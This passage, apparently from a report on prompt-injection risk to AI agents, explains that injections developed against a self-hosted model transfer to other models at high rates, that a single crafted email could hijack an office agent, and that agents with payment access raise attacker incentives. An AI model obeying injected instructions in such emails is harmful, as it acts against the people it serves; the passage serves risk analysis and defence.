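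A targeted attacker may not need many attempts on the target. In the competition, the 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Someone could develop an injection on a model they run themselves and then send the office a single email. The company would see only one attack in its logs, but that attack would have a much higher chance of success than the average attempt in the competition.

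The share of inputs that carry an attack can also depend on what agents are able to do. Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injections used to be difficult and often failed to make an AI system do anything useful to the attacker. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. If so, giving an agent access to payments makes a hijack more likely to do harm and also gives attackers more reason to attempt one.
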